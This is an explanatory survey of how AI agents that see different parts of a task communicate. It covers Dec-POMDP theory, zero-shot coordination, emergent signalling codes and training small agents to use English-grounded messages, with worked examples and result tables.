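# Natural-language communication between independent AI agents, and its use in coordinating with unfamiliar people

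## Why agents that see different things need to talk

Natural-language communication between AI agents is the exchange of messages in a human language, such as English, by programs that act in the same environment. An agent here is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller, a player in a video game, or a language model that works with software tools. Agents working on the same task often see different parts of it, and messages let them share what they have seen. Engineers can design a protocol for these messages, and agents can learn their own signals during training, but strangers, including people, already know English. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) gives both reasons for using natural language. It lets independent agents share information when each sees only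 part of the scene, and it "allows zero-shot coordination with humans", which means working well with a person at the first meeting.

Both reasons rest on ideas older than language models, one from the mathematics of teams whose members see different things and the other from the study of conventions.

### Two robots that cannot see each other

Two robots stand on a grid and have to meet as soon as possible. Each can read only its own coordinates. A move sometimes fails, leaving the robot in place, so neither can work out the other's position by counting steps. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) calls this problem Meeting under Uncertainty. It is a case of partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the state of its environment. If the robots combined their readings, they would know both positions.

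The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes it as follows. The environment is in some state $s$, which the agents do not necessarily see. All agents act at the same time, with each agent $i$ choosing an action $a_i$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, each agent receives its own observation $o_i$, and the team receives one shared reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. An agent's policy $\pi_i$ is the rule it uses to choose its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, and a solution is the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. With a small negative reward on every move, the best joint policy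 for the two robots is the one that brings them together fastest.

Planning is much harder when observations are split between agents. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with an incomplete view, exact methods take only exponential time.

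Their proof shows the source of the difficulty by turning a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares of a large floor and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a type of tile for its own square without knowing which square the other has, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one legal pattern. To avoid the penalty whichever squares are picked, the agents need a legal tiling of the entire floor, fixed in advance. If they could tell each other which squares they had been shown, they would need only two tiles that fit together.

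### Adding messages

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem (2011)* points out that the plain Dec-POMDP contains no set of messages. Goldman and Zilberstein's extension, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds an alphabet of messages and a penalty for sending each one. The alphabet includes a null message, which carries no penalty and lets an agent stay silent. In each round an agent observes the result of its last action, sends a message, receives the other agent's message and then acts. Its policy has two parts, one for choosing actions and one for choosing messages. Pina, Artaud and De Silva (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the acting part as $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$, the probability of an action given the agent's own history $\tau_i$ and the messages $m_{-i}$ received from the others.

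How much communication helps depends on the penalty for sending messages. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions (2024)* explains that if agents can share everything they see and do, perfectly and without penalty, the team in effect has a single pooled view and can use planning methods for a single agent. If messages carry a penalty, each agent must also decide when a message is worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein show that in the worst case, planning is then as hard as it was without messages.

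They also prove that no language beats reporting one's observations when the agents' observations together determine the state and every message carries the same penalty. Robots that exchange coordinates, for example, could do no better with another language. The result no longer holds when short messages carry a smaller penalty than long ones, because the robots may then do better by sending a single coordinate or the distance to a known landmark.

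That theorem depends on the premise that the agents "share the same language of communication". In the model, a message is a symbol with no meaning of its own, and the joint policy determines what it means to both sender and receiver. A planner who writes both policies can easily make those meanings match. But a robot that receives "3, 7" from a stranger still has to know which number is the column.

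### Three meanings of "independent"

Whether someone has arranged the meanings depends on how the agents were created, and researchers use one word for several different situations.

Independent execution, which every Dec-POMDP assumes, means each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives, with no central controller. Independent learning means each agent updates its own policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Independent development means people built or trained the agents separately, and the agents first interact when they are tested together.

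An agent can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. For example, in centralised training with decentralised execution, the training program may use information that no agent will have later, such as the full state or the other agents' policies, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations and any messages it receives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes this as the dominant approach to cooperative learning among several agents.

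Agents trained this way act independently, but a single training process fitted them to each other. Independent learners are more separate, but not completely. Pina and colleagues gave each agent its own network for acting and its own network for writing messages, with no shared parameters. They found that the message-writing networks received no training signal, because agents learned from the messages they received but the errors a message caused in its listener could not be passed back to the sender. They fixed this by giving each agent its own message as an extra input. Even these agents train together throughout, so each can get used to the other's habits. Some methods called independent also share parameters. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called independent Q-learning in which all the players share one set of network weights.

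Agents lack a common history only when they are developed independently. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which have to deal with one another every day in traffic situations that none of the firms foresaw. A person who meets an agent for the first time is in much the same position as another firm's car.

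### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

Self-play means training or scoring an agent with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play means scoring an agent with partners from other training runs or developers. The two scores can be very different.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how independently trained agents can fail to coordinate. Two robots approach head-on and must swerve. They pass safely if both go right or both go left. Self-play will settle on one side at random, so robots from different training runs will crash half the time. "Swerve right" is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways of acting or signalling, which works only if the partners share it.

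The gap is just as clear in Hanabi, a harder cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and must pass information through a limited supply of hints. In a comparison Hu and colleagues published in 2021, agents trained by an earlier self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 out of a possible 25 with themselves. They averaged 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method, because they relied on a private code that the other agents hadn't learned.

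Zero-shot coordination is the aim of working well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, without joint training. Hu and colleagues defined the problem precisely in a 2020 paper. Designers may agree on a general learning rule but not on the policies it produces, and their agents share no labels for actions or observations. In one example game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to pull one of the nine, but two strangers who do this match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out. The paper's algorithm, other-play, finds this lever by training each agent with partners whose labels are randomly shuffled.

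Researchers dispute what designers may agree on beforehand. Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can produce several incompatible solutions that score equally well under its objective, so designers need a further rule for choosing among them. They proved that an agreed tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but argued that this reveals a flaw in the problem's formulation, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary agreements. They would let designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

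Both versions deliberately leave out knowledge that people share. People who lose a friend in New York can often guess where to go and wait, because places have names and reputations that everybody knows. The label-free problem excludes this kind of knowledge, which includes human language. An agent that coordinates with a stranger by speaking English is therefore doing zero-shot coordination in the ordinary sense, but with help that the strict version forbids.

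### The Cat and Dog game

A very small game can be used to measure that help. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) calls it Cat and Dog. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can end the game at once for a reward of 1, remove the wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the animal too, or use a light bulb on Bob's side, leaving it off or switching it on, with no penalty. Unless she has ended the game, Bob then names an animal or declines. The players share all rewards.

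| Alice | Bob | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | No move | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the light | Names the right animal | 10 |
| Uses the light | Names the wrong animal | −10 |
| Uses the light | Declines | 0.5 |

The light is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Two codes are available, "on means cat" and "on means dog", and they are equally good. If Alice and Bob share one, the light is worth 10. If Bob reads it correctly with probability $p$ and always guesses, it is worth

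$$10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10.$$

With a stranger who is equally likely to hold either code, $p$ is one half and the light is worth 0. Removing the wall is worth 5 with anybody, so the light is better only when $p$ is above three quarters. Bob, in turn, should decline unless he is more than 52.5 per cent sure.

Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play and paired each with every other. About half the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10. Self-play rewards using the light, so every agent had learned to signal with it, but some used one code and some used another. Off-belief learning, their own method, trains an agent to read its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random. The light then carries no information, but an animal in plain view still does. Agents trained this way removed the wall and scored 5 with themselves and with one another, half of what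 a shared code would earn. Hayler and colleagues found that current language models often risk using a code instead.

### One English sentence

In the published game, Alice cannot talk to Bob. Neither group tested a version in which she can also send him one English sentence without reducing the payoff. In that version, she would write "It is a cat", Bob would name a cat, and the pair would earn 10. If the players are honest and read English, this would work the first time they meet, even if Bob comes from another training run or another company, or is a person.

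The sentence is less ambiguous than the light because English is a convention that existed before the agents did, and both players arrive knowing it. This is the basic case for natural language. The structure of the game doesn't distinguish the two signals. Both are cheap talk, and if the words "cat" and "dog" were swapped in both players' policies, the players would score exactly the same. Without labels, the sentence would therefore be as ambiguous as the light to an algorithm such as other-play.

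The designers could publish a code for the light, but only those who adopted it could use it, and it would cover only what the designers foresaw. If a fox turned up behind the wall, the code would have no signal for it, whereas English already has a word. A code might still be enough for one game, and engineers have long written standards of this sort. One is KQML, a language for messages between software agents, which Goldman and Zilberstein mention.

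The figure of 10 assumes that Alice sees the animal correctly, that "cat" and "dog" mean the same to Bob as to her, and that she wants him to know. Later experiments with small trained agents, language models and people test each of these assumptions. The formula for the light also gives the value of Alice's sentence if $p$ now stands for the chance that it leads Bob to the right animal. If Alice misidentifies one animal in ten, the value falls to 8. If she misidentifies one in four, it falls to 5, the same as removing the wall. Removing the wall requires neither good eyesight from Alice nor a shared vocabulary, because Bob looks for himself. If she lies every time and he believes her, the pair loses 10.

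In Cat and Dog she has no reason to lie, since the two share every reward. In other games, the players' goals conflict. Sarkar and colleagues study a version of Among Us, a video game in which a group of crewmates must find the imposter who is killing them. Each player sees only the room it is in, and a crewmate doing a task sees nothing until the task is done. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss in English what they saw and then vote on whom to eject. The imposter joins the discussion and avoids ejection by casting suspicion on others.

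## Letting agents invent their own signals

One way to give a team of agents a language is to let them invent it. The builder supplies only a channel, such as a light with two positions or a list of numbered symbols, and a task the agents cannot do well without communicating. The signals mean nothing at first. The agents try them out, and training strengthens the uses that lead to reward. Researchers call a signalling system that develops this way emergent communication.

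### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two ways to train such a team with neural networks.

In reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, a message is another kind of action. At each step, an agent's network takes in the agent's own observation, the messages the others sent one step earlier, and a memory of what has happened so far. It then estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action and each possible message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, but occasionally picks at random to explore. It then uses the reward it receives, which is its only feedback on the message, to correct its estimates for the choices it made.

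Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, gives the sender much more feedback on its messages. During training, the sender's network produces a number instead of choosing a symbol. The training program adds random noise to the number, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and feeds it directly into the receiver's network. If the receiver misjudges the reward, the program can trace the error back through the message and into the sender's network. The result, called the gradient, shows whether the sender's number should have been higher or lower. After training, each number becomes a single bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. The noise prepares the agents for this rounding because it makes close numbers hard to tell apart, so the sender learns to use values that are far apart.

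Agents trained with either method can act independently, but only RIAL lets them learn independently, and only when each agent has its own network. DIAL needs a training program with access to the internals of both agents. Rival firms would be unlikely to grant that access, and a person could not provide it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that a continuous channel like DIAL's turns the team into one large network.

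Agents that learned independently did worse in some of the experiments. One task was a riddle in which a warden sends one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can switch the bulb on or off, and can announce that everybody has visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is correct and die if it is wrong. With three prisoners, every version of both methods found the best strategy. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents with no light bulb. In another task, two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time. DIAL produced a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed.

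### Why independent learners get stuck

A cut-down version of Cat and Dog shows what goes wrong. The two animals are still equally likely, but now Alice can only use the light, Bob must name an animal, and they score 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Suppose Alice switches the light on with probability $a$ when she sees a cat and $b$ when she sees a dog, and Bob says "cat" with probability $c$ when the light is on and $d$ when it is off. Their expected score is

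$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)(c-d).$$

If Alice's signals are random, $a$ equals $b$, and all of Bob's policies score one half. If Bob ignores the light, $c$ equals $d$, and how Alice uses it doesn't affect the score. When both are true, neither Alice nor Bob can raise the score by changing policy alone, even though changing together could raise it to 1.

In this game, even a slight accidental pattern in Alice's signals gives Bob something to learn from and can lead the agents out of this trap, but Bob gains little by learning it. If $a - b$ is 0.02, he wins only one extra game in a hundred even if he responds to her signals perfectly.

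In other games, the listener learns nothing from a faint pattern in the speaker's signals. If seven animals in ten are cats, Bob can win 70 per cent of the time by always saying "cat". He should say "dog" only after a signal that Alice sends more than $7/3$ times as often for dogs as for cats. Until her signals are that clear, his best policy is to ignore her. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) make this argument in general form in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They add that training often rewards random behaviour to keep agents exploring, which pushes the speaker back towards random signals.

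### Rewarding signalling and listening

The two factors in the formula correspond to two terms from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent changes how it behaves, compared with receiving a blank message. In Cat and Dog, $a-b$ measures Alice's signalling and $c-d$ measures Bob's listening.

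Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal even when no one listens. In simple matrix games, some agents sent messages that predicted their own next move, but their partners ignored the messages. The signalling was a by-product of the task and the design of the networks. Meaningful messages therefore don't prove that agents are communicating, and researchers have since developed several ways to measure whether messages affect the agents that receive them.

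Eccles and colleagues turned both ideas into extra training objectives for RIAL. The speaker's objective is based on the mutual information between its message $m$ and its experience $x$,

$$I(m;x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x),$$

where $H$ measures unpredictability. The value is high when the speaker uses many different messages overall but a predictable one in any given situation. Maximising it directly gave poor results, so they had the speaker aim for a moderate level of $H(m \mid x)$ instead of zero. The listener's objective compares its choice of action when it receives the messages with its choice when they are blanked out, and favours a large difference. Each agent can work out its own objective from its own experience, so learning stays independent.

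They tested the objectives in two games. In the first, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, the speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. The table gives the share of 50 training runs that ended in useful communication.

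| Extra objective | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Either objective helps break the deadlock by changing one agent's behaviour so that the other can gain from communicating. When the listener had to react to messages, the speaker's possible gain from signalling rose first, followed by the listener's gain from listening. The order was reversed when the speaker had to vary its messages.

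The objectives do not favour any particular meaning, and most ways of satisfying them are useless for the task. They get agents to use the channel, but the agents must learn useful signals from the ordinary reward. That learning often stops early. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the finder reported only whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

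### Why outsiders cannot read the result

If training succeeds completely, a team with $n$ objects to talk about and $n$ symbols learns a perfect code, in which every object has its own symbol. There are $n$ choices of symbol for the first object, $n-1$ for the second and so on, which makes $n!$ perfect codes, all earning the same reward. Two objects allow two codes, as with the light in Cat and Dog. Five objects allow 120, and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

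If nothing in training favours one code over another, two separately trained teams with five objects will share a code with probability $1/120$. On average, a listener from one team will understand a speaker from the other one time in five, no better than guessing, because the listener is equally likely to take the speaker's symbol for any of the five objects. In 44 of the 120 possible cases, the listener gets every object wrong.

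In *Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) saw this happen with the digit-sum game. They used Eccles and colleagues' method to train four speaker-listener pairs separately, and each pair formed a different code. When the agents changed partners and trained again, the new code overwrote the old one. Giving each agent a separate output layer for every partner prevented the forgetting, but agents still had to train with each new partner, for 75,000 rounds in this experiment.

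### Do the symbols work like words?

A private code might still be easy for people to pick up if its symbols stood for familiar things. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, looked for such symbols in a game with photographs of 463 kinds of object. A sender and a receiver saw the same two pictures, and the sender, which knew which one was the target, sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The receiver picked the target at least 99 per cent of the time, even with some senders that used only two symbols. In the best case, the sender used 58 symbols, which partly matched categories such as mammals or weapons. When the researchers labelled each symbol with the most common category among its objects, 46 per cent of the objects fitted the label, against about 19 per cent expected by chance.

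Lazaridou and colleagues took this as evidence that the symbols captured general concepts. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the game and then showed the trained agents pairs of random-noise images. The agents still succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Agents trained on a harder version, in which the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kinds of object, scored 87 per cent on noise. Noise contains no recognizable objects, so the agents must have been comparing low-level features of the two images. When the researchers swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. Such a symbol is closer in meaning to "the one with more of this feature" than to "dog".

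Lazaridou and colleagues also ran an online test with people. They trained a new sender that alternated between playing the game and naming pictures from a set of 100 English labels. This training made its messages readable, because each symbol now matched an English word instead of being purely invented. People saw two images and the sender's word, and picked the image that fitted the word better. They chose the right one 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Few of the images showed anything the sender had learned to name, so it had to apply the words it knew to other things. It used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, for instance, and all ten people who saw that pair chose correctly. The 68 per cent may overstate how well the sender communicated, because the researchers used only image pairs on which its trained partner had already succeeded.

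Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked what it takes for an invented code to have the structure of a human language. Their game had 64 objects, one for every combination of four shapes, four colours and four styles. One agent had to learn two attributes of a hidden object by asking another agent two questions. A human-like code would be compositional, with one symbol for "colour?", one for "blue" and so on, so it would work for combinations the agents had never encountered.

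In every condition, the agents scored 100 per cent on the objects they had trained with, but the codes they invented differed greatly between conditions. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. The agents then got both attributes of new objects right only 25.6 per cent of the time. Cutting the vocabulary to 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for a compositional code, raised this to 38.5 per cent, but the meaning of an answer still depended on the round in which the agent gave it. A compositional code appeared only when the researchers cut the answer symbols to 4 and erased the answerer's memory between rounds, which raised the score on new objects to 74.4 per cent.

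A stranger wouldn't understand even this code. The three question symbols can be matched to attributes in $3!$ ways, and the four answers to the values of each attribute in $4!$ ways, so there are at least $3! \times (4!)^3 = 82{,}944$ equally good versions. Structure makes a code easier to learn, since a newcomer needs 15 meanings instead of a separate entry for each of 64 objects, but the newcomer still has to learn those meanings from somebody.

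### Signals a stranger can work out

The counting argument assumes that all codes are equally good. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) removed that assumption in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*. Their agents had simulated bodies and communicated by moving their joints. Some gestures used more energy than others, and some messages came up much more often than others. The most efficient code gives the most common message the gesture that uses the least energy, the second most common the next least, and so on. Two agents that know the message frequencies and the energy each gesture uses could in principle arrive at the same code without ever meeting.

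In practice the agents often missed it. In a simplified test with five messages and ten signals, agents understood their training partners 97 per cent of the time. With new partners they scored 15 per cent when signals used no energy and 58 per cent when they did. Always guessing the most common message would have scored 44 per cent. When the agents had full bodies and ten messages, an observer trained by watching some agents could identify up to 61 per cent of other agents' gestures, against 34 per cent for guessing. It reached 61 per cent only when told how much energy each gesture used.

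The follow-up, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), addressed the problem that several signals may be equally tiring. In that case, ordinary self-play scored 95 per cent with training partners and 24 per cent with strangers. The paper's algorithm trains several teams, finds the relabellings that turn one team's code into another's, and trains new teams with those labels shuffled, as other-play does in the lever game. It scored 93 per cent with strangers. When the researchers made all signals effortless and all five messages equally common, it scored 20 per cent, the expected chance level for five messages.

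So strangers can share an invented code if one code stands out in their situation. But the partners in these experiments were all machines that used the same learning method, and a ranking by effort can convey only a few messages, so it would be a slow way to explain, for example, which tunnel the treasure is in and why the bridge on the way there is unsafe.

### What later work kept and dropped

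Engineers kept using invented signals for teams that train together and stay together, where a private code does no harm. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication (2022)* describes successors to RIAL and DIAL that also learn whether to send a message and to whom. Some researchers still study how languages begin. *From Grunts to Lexicons (2025)*, for example, is about agents that forage together.

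Researchers largely stopped using symbols with no preset meaning for agents that have to talk to people. Lazaridou and Baroni, reviewing the field in 2020, complained that most experiments tested agents only with the partners they had trained with, and described a shift towards starting from human language. The newer work kept the games and the reward for successful communication, and mixed play with lessons in English, as Lazaridou and colleagues had done in 2016. The reward created a new problem, because it can shift words away from their ordinary meanings. An agent trained to produce fluent English can remain fluent while using "dogs" to mean cats.

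## Teaching small agents a human language along with the task

Builders combine play with supervised learning, which trains the agents on examples of what a competent speaker would say in particular situations. The reward in play favours messages that help the team, and the examples steer the agents towards wording that an outsider can read.

### Lessons before play

One early approach was to let agents invent a language through play and then correct it into English. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared this with the reverse order, in which agents study examples first and then play.

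In the first of two games, a speaker described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener had to reconstruct it. The language to be learned was artificial, with one word for each of the 60 values. In the second game, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener picked it out from ten. The aim in both was a listener that could understand an expert speaker describing things the listener had not encountered in training.

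Studying all the examples before any play gave the best results, because later lessons can disrupt a code the agents already share. Suppose two agents play first and settle on a code in which "cat" means a fox, "dog" means a cat and "fox" means a dog. If a lesson then teaches them that "cat" means a cat, two words mean a cat and none means a fox. The agents have lost a working code without learning English. Lowe and colleagues saw this happen in a simplified object game with ten words. When the agents played first, later examples for four of the words corrected those four but left them clashing with the rest. When the agents studied first, they gave the remaining words separate meanings during play, and the whole vocabulary worked.

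However, the agents cannot learn the usual meanings of the remaining six words through play, because all $6! = 720$ ways to match those words to meanings earn the same reward. Unless the examples reveal a pattern that extends to the other words, a stranger can rely only on the four words from the lessons.

In the photograph game, agents did badly when lessons were followed only by play, and better when the two kept alternating. Each round of play usually made the listener worse at understanding English descriptions, but the next round of lessons more than made up for the loss. Alternating also beat lessons alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 examples. Lowe and colleagues concluded that play acts as a regulariser, which means it keeps a network from fitting its examples too narrowly.

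Even agents trained on the same English were not interchangeable. The researchers trained 50 agents from different random starting points on 10,000 examples and paired them up. Scores varied between pairs, and agents did slightly better with the partners they had trained with. Combining the 50 agents into a single "student" produced a better listener than training one agent alone.

### LangGround

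Both of those games end after one message and one guess. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) applied the same mixture of reward and examples to tasks that take many steps. Its method, LangGround, uses examples from a language model because human examples are expensive and reinforcement learning needs a lot of data.

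In the main tests, three predators search a five-by-five grid for a prey that does not move, and finish when all three have reached it. The predators have a vision range of one square in one task and no vision in another, where they find the prey only by landing on it. In a third task, search and rescue, three agents move between five rooms to defuse five bombs. Defusing a bomb takes up to three coloured wire cutters, used in the right order, and each agent carries only two of the three colours.

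Teams of GPT-4 agents first played these tasks. A program described each agent's view in English and turned the agent's replies into moves. The prompts explained the rules but gave no advice on how to coordinate. This produced between 1,893 and 2,550 records per task, each linking what an agent saw and did to the message it sent. An embedding model then turned every message into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for messages with similar meanings.

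The small agents also send lists of 256 numbers. During training, whenever an agent's situation and action match a record, the program compares the agent's message with the embedded sentence from that record. The quantity to be minimised is

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_{sup}, \qquad L_{sup} = \sum_t \sum_i \left[1 - \cos(c_t^i, d_t^i)\right].$$

$L_{RL}$ is the usual loss from the reward, $c_t^i$ is agent $i$'s message at step $t$, and $d_t^i$ is the embedded reference sentence. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the term in brackets is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an unrelated message. If no record matches, the agent learns only from the reward. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much matching the reference sentence counts relative to the reward. The agents did not learn the task when $\lambda$ was too high, and their messages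 did not line up with English when it was too low.

The agents' messages are lists of 256 numbers, not words. To translate a message into English, a program finds the stored sentence whose embedding is closest to the message. For example, it translated one group of messages from agents in square (0, 3) as "moving down from (0, 3)". The embedding model does the reverse, converting an English sentence into numbers that the agents receive like any other message.

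Adding the language training did not make the agents worse at their tasks. Teams of LangGround agents did about as well as the best rival method in the two prey tasks and finished search and rescue in fewer steps than any rival. Li and colleagues think this is because the reference messages came from competent players, so imitating the messages also taught the agents something about how to act.

### Two trained agents and one stranger

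The researchers then put two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent that had not trained with them. They used language models in place of people, citing limits on time and resources. The GPT-4 agent was also easy for the small agents to understand, because the same model had written the messages they learned from.

The table gives each kind of team's average number of steps to finish over 24 episodes, with the standard deviation. Fewer steps are better. The aeComm baseline learns an invented code with no link to English.

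| Team | Prey, vision of one square | Prey, no vision | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround only | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-4 only | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |
| LangGround and GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| aeComm and GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| Silent agents and GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |

Mixed teams with LangGround were faster than mixed teams with aeComm in both prey tasks but slower in search and rescue. The differences were 1.8 and 2.0 steps in the prey tasks and 2.9 steps in search and rescue. If the 24 episodes are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.9 steps, so any of the differences could easily be chance.

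The advantage over silent agents is much clearer. Without vision, teams with silent agents reached the 20-step limit in every episode. But this is weak evidence that English itself helped, because the two trained agents in each non-silent team could also talk to each other. The aeComm agents beat the silent ones in the same task even though GPT-4 could get nothing useful from their code. The comparison with aeComm is therefore a better test of whether the stranger understood anything, but its result was inconclusive.

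Li and colleagues suggest that in the harder rescue task, the reward pulled messages away from ordinary English and towards whatever helped the training partners, even though $\lambda$ was 10, compared with 1 in the prey tasks. Translation may also have contributed. Messages in search and rescue name rooms, bombs and colours and ask teammates to do things, so the closest stored sentence can be nearly right and still send someone to the wrong room.

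### Situations without an example

A builder cannot collect a sentence for every situation, so it matters how agents communicate in situations without one. Li and colleagues trained agents on a larger, ten-by-ten grid and supplied reference sentences for only some of the states. Focusing on the states without examples, they measured how closely the agents' messages matched what GPT-4 would have sent, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and phrases a sentence shares with a reference.

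| Share of states with reference sentences | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.775 | 0.667 | 0.304 | 0.188 |
| BLEU | 0.633 | 0.498 | 0.308 | 0.224 |

When three quarters of the states were covered, the agents filled in the rest fairly well. When only half were covered, their communication lost most of its resemblance to English, and the teams also did worse at the task.

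In a smaller test, the researchers removed four prey locations from training and looked at the messages the agents later sent about them. All four had high similarity scores, between 0.78 and 0.82. Three of the example translations named the right square, but the one for a prey at (1, 1) put it at (1, 0). That message scored 0.81, the same as one of the correct messages. An average similarity score can therefore miss the kind of mistake that matters most to a partner who acts on the message.

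### Sending actual words

*Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language* (Eloff and Engelbrecht, 2021) is a small early example of agents that write their messages in words. A guide that could see a maze sent instructions of up to four words, from a vocabulary of 31, to a "blindfolded" agent that had to walk through it. Each agent first trained with a hand-written program in the other role. When the two agents were paired, they succeeded in 68 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the maze. After the walker trained on the guide's messages, they solved every maze.

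The messages were recognisably English, with an average BLEU score of 0.85 against 0.24 for random words, but the walker did not always follow them. In one case the instruction was to move down one square, and the walker moved down and then left, which took it to the goal. The goal was in the same place throughout training, so the walker may have learned part of the route. The pair could therefore get a perfect score even if the walker had stopped taking the messages literally.

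Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) developed the approach much further in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, LAMARL, every agent has one network that writes words and another that reads them, and both learn while the agent learns its task.

The examples come from a set of hand-written rules, called an oracle, that turns what an agent sees into a short description such as "Prey North East". The vocabulary for chasing prey has six words: "Prey", "Center" and the four compass directions. The largest vocabulary, for a task with coloured landmarks, has eleven.

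LAMARL has a separate language loss for writing and for reading. The writing network learns by captioning. It sees a representation of the agent's observation $o$ and has to predict the oracle's description $w_1, \dots, w_K$ one word at a time, with the loss

$$L_{capt} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \hat{p}(w_k \mid o, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}).$$

This is small when the network gives each correct next word a high probability.

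The reading network learns by contrast. A helper network turns the team's observations into a list of numbers, while the reading network does the same for a set of descriptions. The loss for each pairing is

$$\ell_{jk} = \begin{cases} -\cos(v_j, u_k) & \text{if description } k \text{ belongs to observation } j,\\ +\cos(v_j, u_k) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_j$ stands for the observations and $u_k$ for the descriptions. Minimising it brings matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Training adds both language losses to the two that come from the reward. It divides each of the four by its own most recent value, so that none drowns out the rest.

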